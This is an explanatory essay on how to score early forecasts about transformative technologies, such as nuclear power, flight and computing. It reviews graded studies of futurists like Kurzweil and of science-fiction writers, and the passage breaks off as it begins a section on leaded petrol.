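# How early public claims about transformative technologies turned out, and what the record means for judging claims about AI

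## What counts as an early claim, and how it is scored

An early claim is a public claim about a technology's future, made before anyone can observe the technology's main effects. People made many such claims about nuclear power, aviation, the telephone, the computer, the internet, synthetic chemicals and genetic engineering, and they are now making them about artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the claims worth studying concern transformative technologies, which change the way much of an economy or society works, as electricity and the internet did. Researchers who check old claims usually have a present argument in mind. Someone who doubts a warning about AI can cite past panics that came to nothing, while someone who takes it seriously can cite dangers that respectable people dismissed. Neither set of examples settles much without a way to score the claims.

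In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a gathering of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". Homes still have meters, so the prediction failed, but a fuller assessment starts with what Strauss meant. Thomas Wellock, historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), examines this in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. Defenders of the nuclear industry have long maintained that Strauss meant fusion, then the subject of a secret government programme, rather than the fission that drives commercial reactors. Wellock found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. When radio interviewers asked a few days later about power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors, Strauss repeated the phrase, compared such power to unmetered water, and said the day might be "close at hand".

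So the claim was about fission and had no firm date. In the same passage, Strauss also predicted an end to great regional famines, fast and safe travel by sea and air, and much longer lives. The Atlantic Council's *Is power ever too cheap to meter?* (2018) counts much of this as true by 2018. That reading is generous, since nobody travels effortlessly under the sea, but the prediction people still quote, that electricity would be too cheap to meter, failed. It did not represent expert opinion either. The president of an Ohio utility called it "a myth", the trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion", and Strauss had told the audience that he was speaking only for himself. The line is therefore not evidence of what the power industry believed in 1954.

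### Four kinds of claim

Different kinds of claims need different evidence to score. A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do, and usually by when. A working prototype or a series of prices can settle it. A harm warning is a claim that the technology will or may cause a particular kind of damage, and checking it can take decades of health records or accident counts. Other claims are about what people will use the technology for and who will make money from it. Some are about the effects of rules, such as whether a ban will destroy an industry or a licence will keep the public safe. These are especially hard to check because the grader has to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

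A forecaster can be right about one part of a claim and wrong about another. The programmer Dan Luu, who graded several well-known futurists, judged that Patrick Dixon was roughly right about the falling cost of telephone lines but wrong to conclude that households would have many lines each. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied old forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described a similar pattern in *Futurism's Track Record*. His impression was that futurists predicted fairly well what would be technically feasible, expected it too early, and showed little ability to foresee social consequences or which products would sell. He based this on his reading, not on a count of forecasts.

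### From a claim to a score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, but mostly failed to find usable figures. Most of the arguments he found were anecdotal, with optimists about forecasting listing prescient quotations and pessimists listing embarrassing ones. His account of what went wrong with the more systematic studies is also a guide to measuring forecast accuracy properly.

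The grader first sets a rule for collecting claims, such as taking every dated statement in a certain book, and follows it regardless of how the claims turned out. The grader then sets resolution criteria for deciding whether each claim came true. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 needs almost no added criteria. A 1964 forecast of a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991 needs a definition of "wide", because the growth of the internet makes the forecast true in different decades depending on whether the word means thousands, millions or billions of people.

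The next step is to look up what happened, which can be hard. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. The researchers Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources, but neither had a figure for 2000, so they had to guess from the years on either side.

A claim's score should reflect how hard it was to get right as well as whether it came true. A forecaster can build a perfect record from safe predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. According to Luu, the economist Bryan Caplan won all 23 of his public bets, largely by taking the safe side against people with wild opinions. A grader therefore compares the claims with what a simple method would have predicted: a straight-line continuation of the trend, a poll of educated people at the time, or a base rate, meaning how often the outcome occurred in similar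 past cases. In his studies of expert judgement, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave every question a fixed set of answers so that he could compare experts with random guessing, which gets half the questions right when there are two possible answers and a third when there are three. Old technology forecasts almost never have a fixed set of answers.

The simplest summary of the results is the hit rate, the share of checkable claims that came true. It doesn't account for how confident the forecaster was. If half of a person's forecasts come true, that is a good result if they gave each a 50% chance and a poor one if they gave each 90%. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely occur. But as Muehlhauser points out, a person can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything useful,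 for example by saying "50%" before every toss of a fair coin.

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² across a set of forecasts, where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% claim scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it comes true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster correctly believes that an event has a 70% chance, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while saying 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

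The long-range forecasts that Muehlhauser read seldom gave numerical probabilities. Most used words such as "possibly" and "likely", which readers interpret very differently. A grader can treat a flat assertion as a 100% claim, though few authors would accept that as a fair reading. The Brier score is then the share of claims that turned out wrong.

### Warnings and harms

Warnings need a further piece of bookkeeping, because silence can be wrong too. Every case falls into one of four cells.

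| | Harm followed | No harm, or far less than feared |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sound warning | False alarm, or self-defeating warning |
| No warning | Missed harm | Justified calm |

A list of silly fears, however long, fills only the top right cell. Suppose it has 20 entries. If people issued 25 warnings in the period, four in five were false alarms, and it would have been sensible to ignore new ones. If they issued 200 and the other 180 were sound, ignoring them would have been disastrous. The list would be identical in both cases, so it can't show whether warnings deserved attention. It also leaves out the bottom row, where harms arrived without a warning. A list of tragically ignored warnings has a similar defect, since it leaves out the warnings that people were right to ignore. Calculating a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a warning is where the harm is real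 than where it is not, requires the other cells too.

The grader also has to decide whose view to score. If one chemist warns of a harm, the rest of the profession sees no danger, and the harm occurs, the case is a sound warning if the grader scores the chemist and a missed harm if the grader scores prevailing opinion.

A self-defeating warning leads people to prevent the harm it predicts, so it later looks mistaken. For example, an engineer warns that a dam will burst, the owner drains the reservoir, and the dam stands for another century. Scored on the outcome alone, the warning was a false alarm. The idea is sound, but anyone who has made a bad prediction can use it as an excuse, so it needs evidence that somebody acted, that they acted at least partly because of the warning, and that the harm would otherwise have happened.

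Sometimes a forecast's original wording rules out the excuse that people acted in time to prevent the outcome. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by forecasting that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". He allowed that growing more food could save many lives, but he predicted starvation on that scale whatever people did, so the forecast can't be defended by pointing to what they did later.

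### What distorts the record

Famous quotations are a very poor sample of early claims because people remember them for being funny or uncanny. Some are not real. The best-known bad forecast about computers, that there is a world market for maybe five of them, is usually attributed to Thomas Watson, head of IBM, in 1943, but no record from the time shows him saying it. The closest match is a remark his son, Thomas Watson Jr., made to IBM's shareholders in 1953. He was reporting sales of one particular machine, for which the company had expected five orders and received eighteen.

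Undeserved credit arises the same way. Admirers say the designer Buckminster Fuller foresaw Bitcoin because he once spoke in an interview of a future accounting system for wealth based on energy. Luu listened to the interview and found that Bitcoin has almost none of the properties Fuller described. Making many predictions also helps a reputation. Luu points out that a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 correct ones to advertise.

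Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been obvious, is harder to correct for. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in the 1990s that China would be a powerful economic player by 2009. In a later online discussion of his predictions, one commenter dismissed this one as obvious, since China was already the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999 and was growing fast. Another replied that Japan had once looked unstoppable too, and that anyone who found such things obvious should bet a thousand dollars on China's next decade. The first commenter declined to bet on an exact growth rate. The second also saw little point in redoing the forecast from 1999 sources, because people who were wrong about China don't cite their old articles.

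### One forecaster, 86% and 7%

Ray Kurzweil has published dated predictions since the 1980s, on the theory that information technology improves exponentially and therefore predictably. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, reported that 86% of the predictions had come true. Luu checked and got 7%, though both figures come from counting predictions.

The 86% is Kurzweil's own grade. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, marking 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Diamandis presented this as the record of all Kurzweil's predictions since the 1990s, and cited a Wikipedia list that contains a different set, due from 1985 to 2019. Luu graded the Wikipedia list. Two rounds of volunteer grading fall between Kurzweil's grade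 and Luu's. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had two groups of volunteers mark them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second round in 2020 did the same for 105 statements about 2019.

| Claims | Grader | What counts as a hit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil | Correct or "essentially correct" | 86% |
| 147 for 2009 | Kurzweil | Entirely correct | 78% |
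| 172 for 2009 | Nine volunteers recruited by Armstrong | Votes of "true" or "weakly true" | 42% |
| 172 for 2009 | Second group of volunteers | Votes of "true" or "weakly true" | 30% |
| 105 for 2019 | 34 volunteers | Votes of "true" | 12% |
| 105 for 2019 | The same votes, recounted by Luu | Average vote rounds to "true" | 3% |
| 59 due 1985–2019 | Luu | True as written | 7% |

Most of the fall comes from changing the judge. For the same book and target year, the share marked correct drops from 86% when Kurzweil grades his own predictions to 42% or 30% when someone else does. Kurzweil had written that cables would be disappearing by 2009, and he marked this correct because wireless devices were spreading and he had never said the cables would be gone. Luu marked it false because cables had not come close to disappearing even in 2022. Kurzweil also marked his prediction of displays built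 into eyeglasses correct because some soldiers and hobbyists wore them. Luu objected that pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999, so such limited use could not count as a successful forecast. Kurzweil rated his claim that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies "essentially correct", partly by counting each core of a processor as a computer.

Kurzweil's score is eight points higher because he counts twelve late claims as "essentially correct", meaning that he expected them to come true within a few years. He defends this by citing his bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. If one passes in 2033, he writes, he will lose the money, but his picture of the future will still have been far closer than that of critics who expected it centuries later or never. That is a reasonable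 defense of his general outlook, but a poor reason to score a claim as correct when it missed its date.

How a text is divided into separate predictions matters more than one might think. Different people have counted 108, 147 and 172 predictions in Kurzweil's book. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reproduces the count of 108, on which his own grade comes to 94%. One of the volunteers in 2013 noticed that the book wrongly forecast intelligent roads for long-distance travel, but earned a separate point for correctly adding that local roads would still be mostly conventional.

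The score also depends on how the votes are combined. To get the 3% figure, Luu counts a claim as true only if its average vote, on a scale where 1 is true and 5 is false, rounds to 1. If four volunteers in five say "true" and the fifth says "false", the average is 1.8 and the claim fails. Luu rejects simply tallying the votes because the volunteers could skip statements. That concern is fair for the 2013 round, in which one person rated every statement, another rated 68% and everyone else rated less than half, although Armstrong found that weighting each assessor equally made very little difference. The concern is weaker for 2020, when the average volunteer rated 91 of the 105 statements.

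Luu's own figure of 7% comes from four correct predictions among 59 rated claims, and it rises to 11% if three more debatable ones are included. Luu rated the claims alone and strictly, and left several unrated as not worth looking up. Strict scoring sometimes loses information. Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms would be in wide use by 2019, and Luu scored this false because the claim required both, though neural networks were widely used by then.

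The fairest accuracy figure for Kurzweil's predictions ten years out is probably between 30% and 42%, and his predictions for 2019 did clearly worse. He is right to object when critics pick five misses out of 147 predictions and stop there, but he scored those predictions himself.

None of these figures measures skill. Armstrong judged even 30% to be much better than chance, but readers immediately asked what chance would be, and nobody had a good answer. Luu found that the hits on his list were mostly dull, such as the absence of a global economic collapse and the continued spread of cochlear implants. To measure skill, a grader would need someone else's judgments of the same statements, written down in 1999. One reader of the 2013 results remembered reading the book in high school and marking which predictions seemed right, and promised to check whether the copy was still at home.

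## Forecasts of what would be possible, and when

Larger studies of capability forecasts rarely have such a baseline either. But they cover many forecasters besides Kurzweil and many fields besides computing, so they give a better idea of how often people foresee what a technology will do and where their forecasts tend to go wrong.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight people with experience in science and industry how the list had turned out. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, each judge worked alone and rated every forecast from 1 to 5, where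 1 was a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 was a good one that had come true, 3 might still happen, 4 was wrong and 5 made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

About 45 of the 100 forecasts were right. Albright sorted them into nine fields, and about 80% were right in computers and communication, compared with about half or less in each of the other eight, which included transport, health, materials, defence and aerospace. The judges gave their highest marks to cheap high-capacity communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, television broadcast from satellites straight to homes, and a long list of uses for lasers. They gave their lowest marks to human hibernation, cheap missile defence and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. The mark for nuclear explosives was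 a little harsh, since the Soviet Union set off more than a hundred for civil purposes between 1965 and 1988, but the practice never spread.

The overall figure changed less than Kurzweil's did when someone else graded the forecasts. Andy Hines, who teaches foresight at the University of Houston, thought it looked low, graded the same 100 forecasts and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close. Hines had just reread the study and Albright was a former colleague, so his check was not blind. The eight judges also disagreed a good deal about how many of the innovations had occurred.

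Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected about that many to come true. He supports this reading with a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That means 17% to 83%, so the 100 likelier ones should all be above 83%. If they gave each of the 100 a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score is 0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance. Their list of things "very likely" to happen by a stated year is also hard to reconcile with their statement that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

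### Being right about the date

All 100 items had the same deadline, so the list can't show whether people get dates right. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) covered forecasts that named a year. Of the nine attributes it tested, only the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast date was had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

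A forecast counted as successful if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, an event forecast in 2000 for 2010 had to happen between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, about 38 or 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with only 14% of those looking further. The allowed error grows with the horizon, reaching six years either way for a forecast twenty years ahead, so a stricter standard doesn't explain the lower success rate of long-range forecasts.

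Kott and Perconti (2018), who both worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more positive conclusion in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They collected forecasts of ground-warfare technology for about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. They discarded vague statements and removed the caveats from the rest, which left 81 forecasts. One was that robotic ground vehicles would act as scouts. Ten senior Army scientists rated the forecasts in their own areas from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". A technology counted as real if anyone in the world had tested and qualified a complete system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally.

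The average score was 0.76. The 38 forecasts about information technologies (sensing, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare) averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical technologies (weapons, protection and vehicles) averaged 0.65. Forecasts about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and forecasts about weapons aimed at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. If a score of at least 0.5 counts as correct, 36 of the 38 information forecasts and 30 of the 43 physical ones were correct. A gap that large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand.

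These forecasts did well over 20 to 30 years, while Fye's team found a 14% success rate beyond ten years. Most of the difference probably comes from how the forecasts were judged. Kott and Perconti asked whether something existed by 2020, so a weapon that first went on sale in 1999 would have passed. Fye's team would have failed the same forecast because its date was two decades off. A prototype is also an easier standard to meet than a product in general use.

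There are other reasons to be cautious about the 0.76. The raters worked for the Army, and some of these technologies were its own research priorities. The paper also came out two years before the deadline. Kott and Perconti point out a bigger gap: they didn't count important technologies that were missing from the forecasts they studied, so an army that prepared only for those 81 developments could still have been badly surprised.

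Few of these studies allow a comparison with guessing. One exception, which Kott and Perconti describe, is a 1981 exercise on mental health care by Parente and Anderson-Parente. Its forecasters predicted that nine developments would happen within 30 years and nine would not, and they were right about 13 of the 18. Tossing a coin for each would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

### Three novelists and a list of futurists

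People arguing over whether long-range forecasting is hopeless tend to cite two assessments that seem to contradict each other. One is Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, which answered critics who thought the poor record of past futurists was a reason to ignore his claims about AI. Karnofsky asked a small firm, Arb Research, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they had thought a lot about technology but were famous for entertaining people rather than for being right.

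Arb collected 475 files, roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction, and excluded their novels. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Karnofsky reported results for predictions with horizons of at least 30 years, leaving out those Arb had marked "ambiguous or near miss". The last column below counts these as misses, which gives the lowest possible success rate.

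| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated the predictions by difficulty. Among those that went beyond the trend of the time or were unusually detailed, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 and 10, and Heinlein 1 and 16. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books, but wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein predicted in one place that there would still be no cure for the common cold and in another that medicine would have conquered it. Karnofsky called Asimov impressive, Clarke solid and Heinlein unserious, and described the record as a whole as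 "fine".

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found enough checkable predictions to calculate an accuracy rate for only three. Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. Kaku's figure covers only the first part of his 1997 book *Visions*, because Luu gave up on the book. Predictions by others, such as Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, were mostly too vague to score.

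Much of the gap between 44% and 7% comes from which forecasters were scored and over what period. The three futurists Luu scored often gave near dates for their predictions. Dixon, for example, wrote in 1998 that he expected paper-thin display sheets to be in significant use by 2005. The novelists looked much further ahead, which should have made their task harder, but an undated prediction assigned a horizon of several decades also has that long to come true. Karnofsky's choice of novelists may also have raised their score. He did not pick them for accuracy, but a writer whose imagined future had aged badly might not have stayed in the Big Three.

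The grading differed at least as much. Luu graded strictly, counting near misses as misses and ignoring any claim that something "may" happen. Arb was more generous. Luu found that Arb had marked as "unambiguously right" a passage by Asimov's generation of writers that consisted only of questions about computers in professional sport, and another saying that something "may well" happen. However, Arb invited corrections and paid for them. After a reader objected, it agreed to downgrade the credit it had given Heinlein for predicting that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent.

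Jonny Spicer later had a language model grade predictions from one Asimov article (*Automating Arb's Big Three Report*). The model gave the same score as Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both graded. This only weakly supports Arb's grading, because the model's grades were generally harsher at first and Spicer adjusted its instructions to bring them closer to Arb's.

Luu and Karnofsky also had different ideas of a good record. Luu wanted to know whose methods were worth trusting, which rules out a forecaster who is wrong nine times in ten. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything at all about the distant future. He had no numerical standard for "fine" and called it a judgement call. Even a 50% hit rate on hard questions would be plenty for his purpose, since a 50% chance of something enormous is worth preparing for.

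Luu's criticisms lower the novelists' scores, but, as Luu acknowledges, the novelists still score higher than the futurists. A reasonable estimate is that roughly 30 to 40% of the novelists' predictions came true. Many of those predictions were vague, though, so this figure is a poor guide to how often precise, dated forecasts will come true.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Share |
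|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from 1967 for 2000 | Average rating of "good" or better | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated, up to 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated, 11 years or more ahead | Within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 from the 1990s for about 2020 | Complete system exists, with partial credit | 76% |
| Karnofsky | Three novelists, 30 years or more ahead | "Unambiguously right", near misses left out | 32–47% |
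| Luu | Three futurists, mostly 1990s | True as written | 3–10% |

### Why computing came out ahead

Albright found that forecasts about computing did best. Kott and Perconti found much the same 50 years after Kahn and Wiener wrote, using different forecasts and different judges. Fye and colleagues also found this pattern for computers and for robotic or autonomous machines, and nothing else in their data explained it. The pattern is probably real, but the reason for it is less obvious.

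Albright's explanation is that a forecaster in 1967 could already see a sustained trend of computers and communications equipment getting better and cheaper. Lower prices let more people experiment with them, which led to more uses and further improvements. Gordon Moore had pointed out in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Anyone who extended that trend would have got the general direction right.

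But in the 1960s many technologies showed impressive trends. In *Future Shock* (1970), Toffler invited readers to extrapolate the speed of travel, which had risen from 100 miles an hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay observed that someone who extended the trends of 1966 in transport, new materials and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Kahn's institute did roughly that. Electronics was the one area where the same method would have predicted too little. Albright's advice to look for sustained trends is hard to follow because nobody in 1967 knew which trends would continue.

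Kay's point about electronics suggests another explanation. A forecast that something will exist by 2000 comes true if progress is as fast as expected or faster. In a field that moves faster than everyone expects, even people with no special insight will make many correct forecasts. Some of the 80% for computing may therefore reflect how fast the field moved rather than how predictable it was. But Fye's team penalised forecasts for being too late as well as too early, and still found that computing did better, so speed can't be the whole explanation. It does help explain why Kurzweil and Kaku did badly despite writing mostly about computers and related technologies. They expected even faster progress than they got. Kaku, for example, thought the microprocessor would be obsolete by 2020.

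Some trends also lasted longer than others for physical reasons. A smaller electronic switch uses less material and takes less energy to operate, so for decades making switches smaller brought several improvements at once. For aircraft, by contrast, air resistance rises with roughly the square of speed, and the power needed to overcome it with roughly the cube, so flying twice as fast takes about eight times the power. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, entered service in 1976 and retired in 2003 without a successor.

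Progress also depends on money and permission. A programmer can try an idea in an afternoon, while a government can take ten years to develop a new reactor or rocket. NASA's share of US federal spending peaked at over 4% in 1966 and had fallen below 1% by the mid-1970s. Forecasters who extrapolated from the early space programme were assuming that its funding would continue. Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who promoted space settlement, tried to correct for earlier futurists' underestimates of spaceflight. In 1981 he predicted many space colonies by about 2010, with more under construction every year. Clarke made a similar mistake about energy in 1960, when he imagined factories using cheap thermonuclear power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century.

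Finally, the computing forecasts may have been easier. Banks and airlines already used computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use of computers" was a much smaller step from existing technology than human hibernation for months or years. None of the studies has a poll from the time showing how surprising each forecast was, so there is no way to tell how much of the gap is due to this difference in difficulty, though it is probably a fair amount.

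### Claims of impossibility

A forecast that something can't happen is also a capability forecast, and the best-known ones are remembered because they failed. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science what he expected from nuclear physics over the next 20 or 30 years. According to the next day's *Times*, he believed physicists would eventually be able to transform all the elements. But he called this a "very poor and inefficient way of producing energy", and said anyone who hoped to get power from it was "talking moonshine".

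Rutherford had a good argument. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his laboratory by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, many times the proton's own energy. But nearly all the protons missed, because a nucleus is a tiny target and its positive charge repels them, so the apparatus used vastly more energy than came out. The *Times* reported him as saying that physicists could not expect to obtain energy "in this way", and he was right about that. He may have been less sure in private, since Maurice Hankey, a senior British official, later recalled Rutherford's advice to keep an eye on the subject.

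Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read the report in London. He later said that it annoyed him and that he thought about it on his walks. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the two could release four, the four could release eight, and the reaction would continue without anyone firing more particles at the element. After 80 doublings, the number of neutrons would be about the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

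Szilard described the chain reaction in a British patent application in 1934, but he did not know which element would work. He suspected beryllium, then tried other elements without success. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty, which was keeping the patent secret, that the patent was no longer worth maintaining. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found evidence that neutrons split uranium. Enrico Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had a reactor running in Chicago by December 1942. Calder Hall, in the north of England, began supplying the public grid in 1956, within Rutherford's 20 or 30 years.

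Rutherford wrongly generalized from the one method he knew to all possible methods. Szilard saw this flaw almost at once, but it took him years to find out whether another method would work. Someone judging the two men's forecasts in the summer of 1938 would have scored Rutherford as right.

Lord Kelvin, a leading British physicist, wrote in 1896 that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". He was stating what he expected. People often also credit him with the stronger claim that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, but that claim is hard to trace to anything he wrote.

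The American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in *McClure's Magazine* in September 1901 that a machine able to carry one man wherever he liked would require "the discovery of some new metal or some new force". His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so a small model that flies proves little about a big one. This was a sensible reply to Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had flown an unmanned steam-powered model for more than half a mile in 1896 and was building a full-size version.

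The geometry is correct, but lift is proportional to the square of the speed as well as to the wing area. If a machine is k times as long, each square metre of wing has to carry k times the weight, so the machine has to fly √k times as fast. A machine four times as long needs only twice the speed. That required a better engine, but not a new metal or a new force, and petrol engines were improving quickly.

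Langley's full-size flying machine fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903. Two days later the *New York Times* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working one in "from one million to ten million years". The Wright brothers made their first powered flight about ten weeks after that.

In 1908 Wilbur Wright recalled to the Aéro-Club de France that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that man would not fly for fifty years. He said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. Although this account comes from memory seven years later, he had good reason to be pessimistic in 1901, because that summer's glider had produced only about a third of the lift calculated from published tables. That autumn the brothers built a wind tunnel, tested up to 200 small wing shapes and worked out better figures, and they flew two years later.

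Unlike Newcomb's doubt, Wright's doubt after the bad summer seems to have been only about the date. In 1899 he had written to the Smithsonian that he was convinced "human flight is possible and practicable". He was better placed to judge than almost anyone alive, but he was still wrong by nearly half a century because he could not foresee what he would learn from his next experiment.

Looking only at doubts that proved wrong would give a biased sample, just as looking only at failed hopes would. On molecular nanotechnology, the doubters have so far been right. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described "assemblers", machines that could build objects, including copies of themselves, by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were needed. The fear of runaway nanomachines grew out of this forecast. Drexler's main evidence was that living cells already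 contain molecular machines, such as ribosomes, which build proteins by joining small molecules in a specified order.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He said that an assembler would have to hold every atom involved in a chemical reaction to control it, but that its "fingers", themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said that an assembler, like enzymes and ribosomes, could work without holding every atom separately, by bringing together larger molecular pieces that would react through ordinary chemistry. In their published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make steel or silicon chips. Drexler thought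 this objection didn't apply to his machines either, because they were supposed to work without water.

Drexler did not show how to build an assembler, but Smalley did not prove that one is impossible either. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems might achieve. Researchers can now move single atoms with a microscope tip and fold DNA into chosen shapes, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The forecasts with dates have failed. Luu notes that Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to be pervasive by 2019, with nanotubes in place of transistors. The lack of an assembler after 40 years is strong evidence against those who thought assemblers were close, but much weaker evidence that they can never exist, as Szilard's five fruitless years suggest.

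### Too early or too late

Wilbur Wright's forecast was 48 years too pessimistic. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation was too optimistic by at least 26 years. Their error fits Muehlhauser's impression that futurists expect things too soon, but Fye and colleagues found that the forecasts they studied were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it.

Both could be true, since the forecasters were different. Muehlhauser read professional futurists, who tend to be enthusiasts, while Fye's team also drew on government documents and other sober sources. TechCast, another forecasting project, asked experts when industrial countries would reach 30% adoption of various technologies. Kott and Perconti report its average error as "+3/-1 years" at a ten-year horizon. If plus means that adoption came later than forecast, as seems likely, the experts were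 somewhat too optimistic, though far less so than Kurzweil.

Averages of this kind are also hard to calculate when a predicted technology still hasn't arrived, because only a minimum error is known, and it grows every year. If a study leaves such cases out, its forecasters look less overoptimistic than they were. Excessive pessimism is also hard to measure, because people seldom write down a date for something they don't expect.

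The studies agree more about the size of the errors than about their direction. In the data from Fye's team, about six in ten forecasts made for ten years ahead missed by more than three years, and more than eight in ten made for twenty years ahead missed by more than six. The forecasting method made some difference. Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, studied old forecasts for the US Defense Department in 2012. In that study, forecasts that extended measured trends did better on timing than those that relied on opinion, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026).

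Extending a trend helps only if the forecaster measures it honestly. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year, so that people could hope to live indefinitely. Luu found that it was actually rising by about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029.

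## Warnings of harm to health and the environment

Warnings that a chemical is harmful are harder to check than claims that a machine can fly, which anyone can verify by watching. The harm may take decades to show up in health records, and by then millions of people may depend on the product. People usually argued over early warnings before anyone had the data to settle the matter.

### Leaded petrol

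In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) wanted a fuel additive to stop engine knock, which happens when petrol ignites too early in the cylinder. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead prevented knock. GM, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive and kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and advertising.

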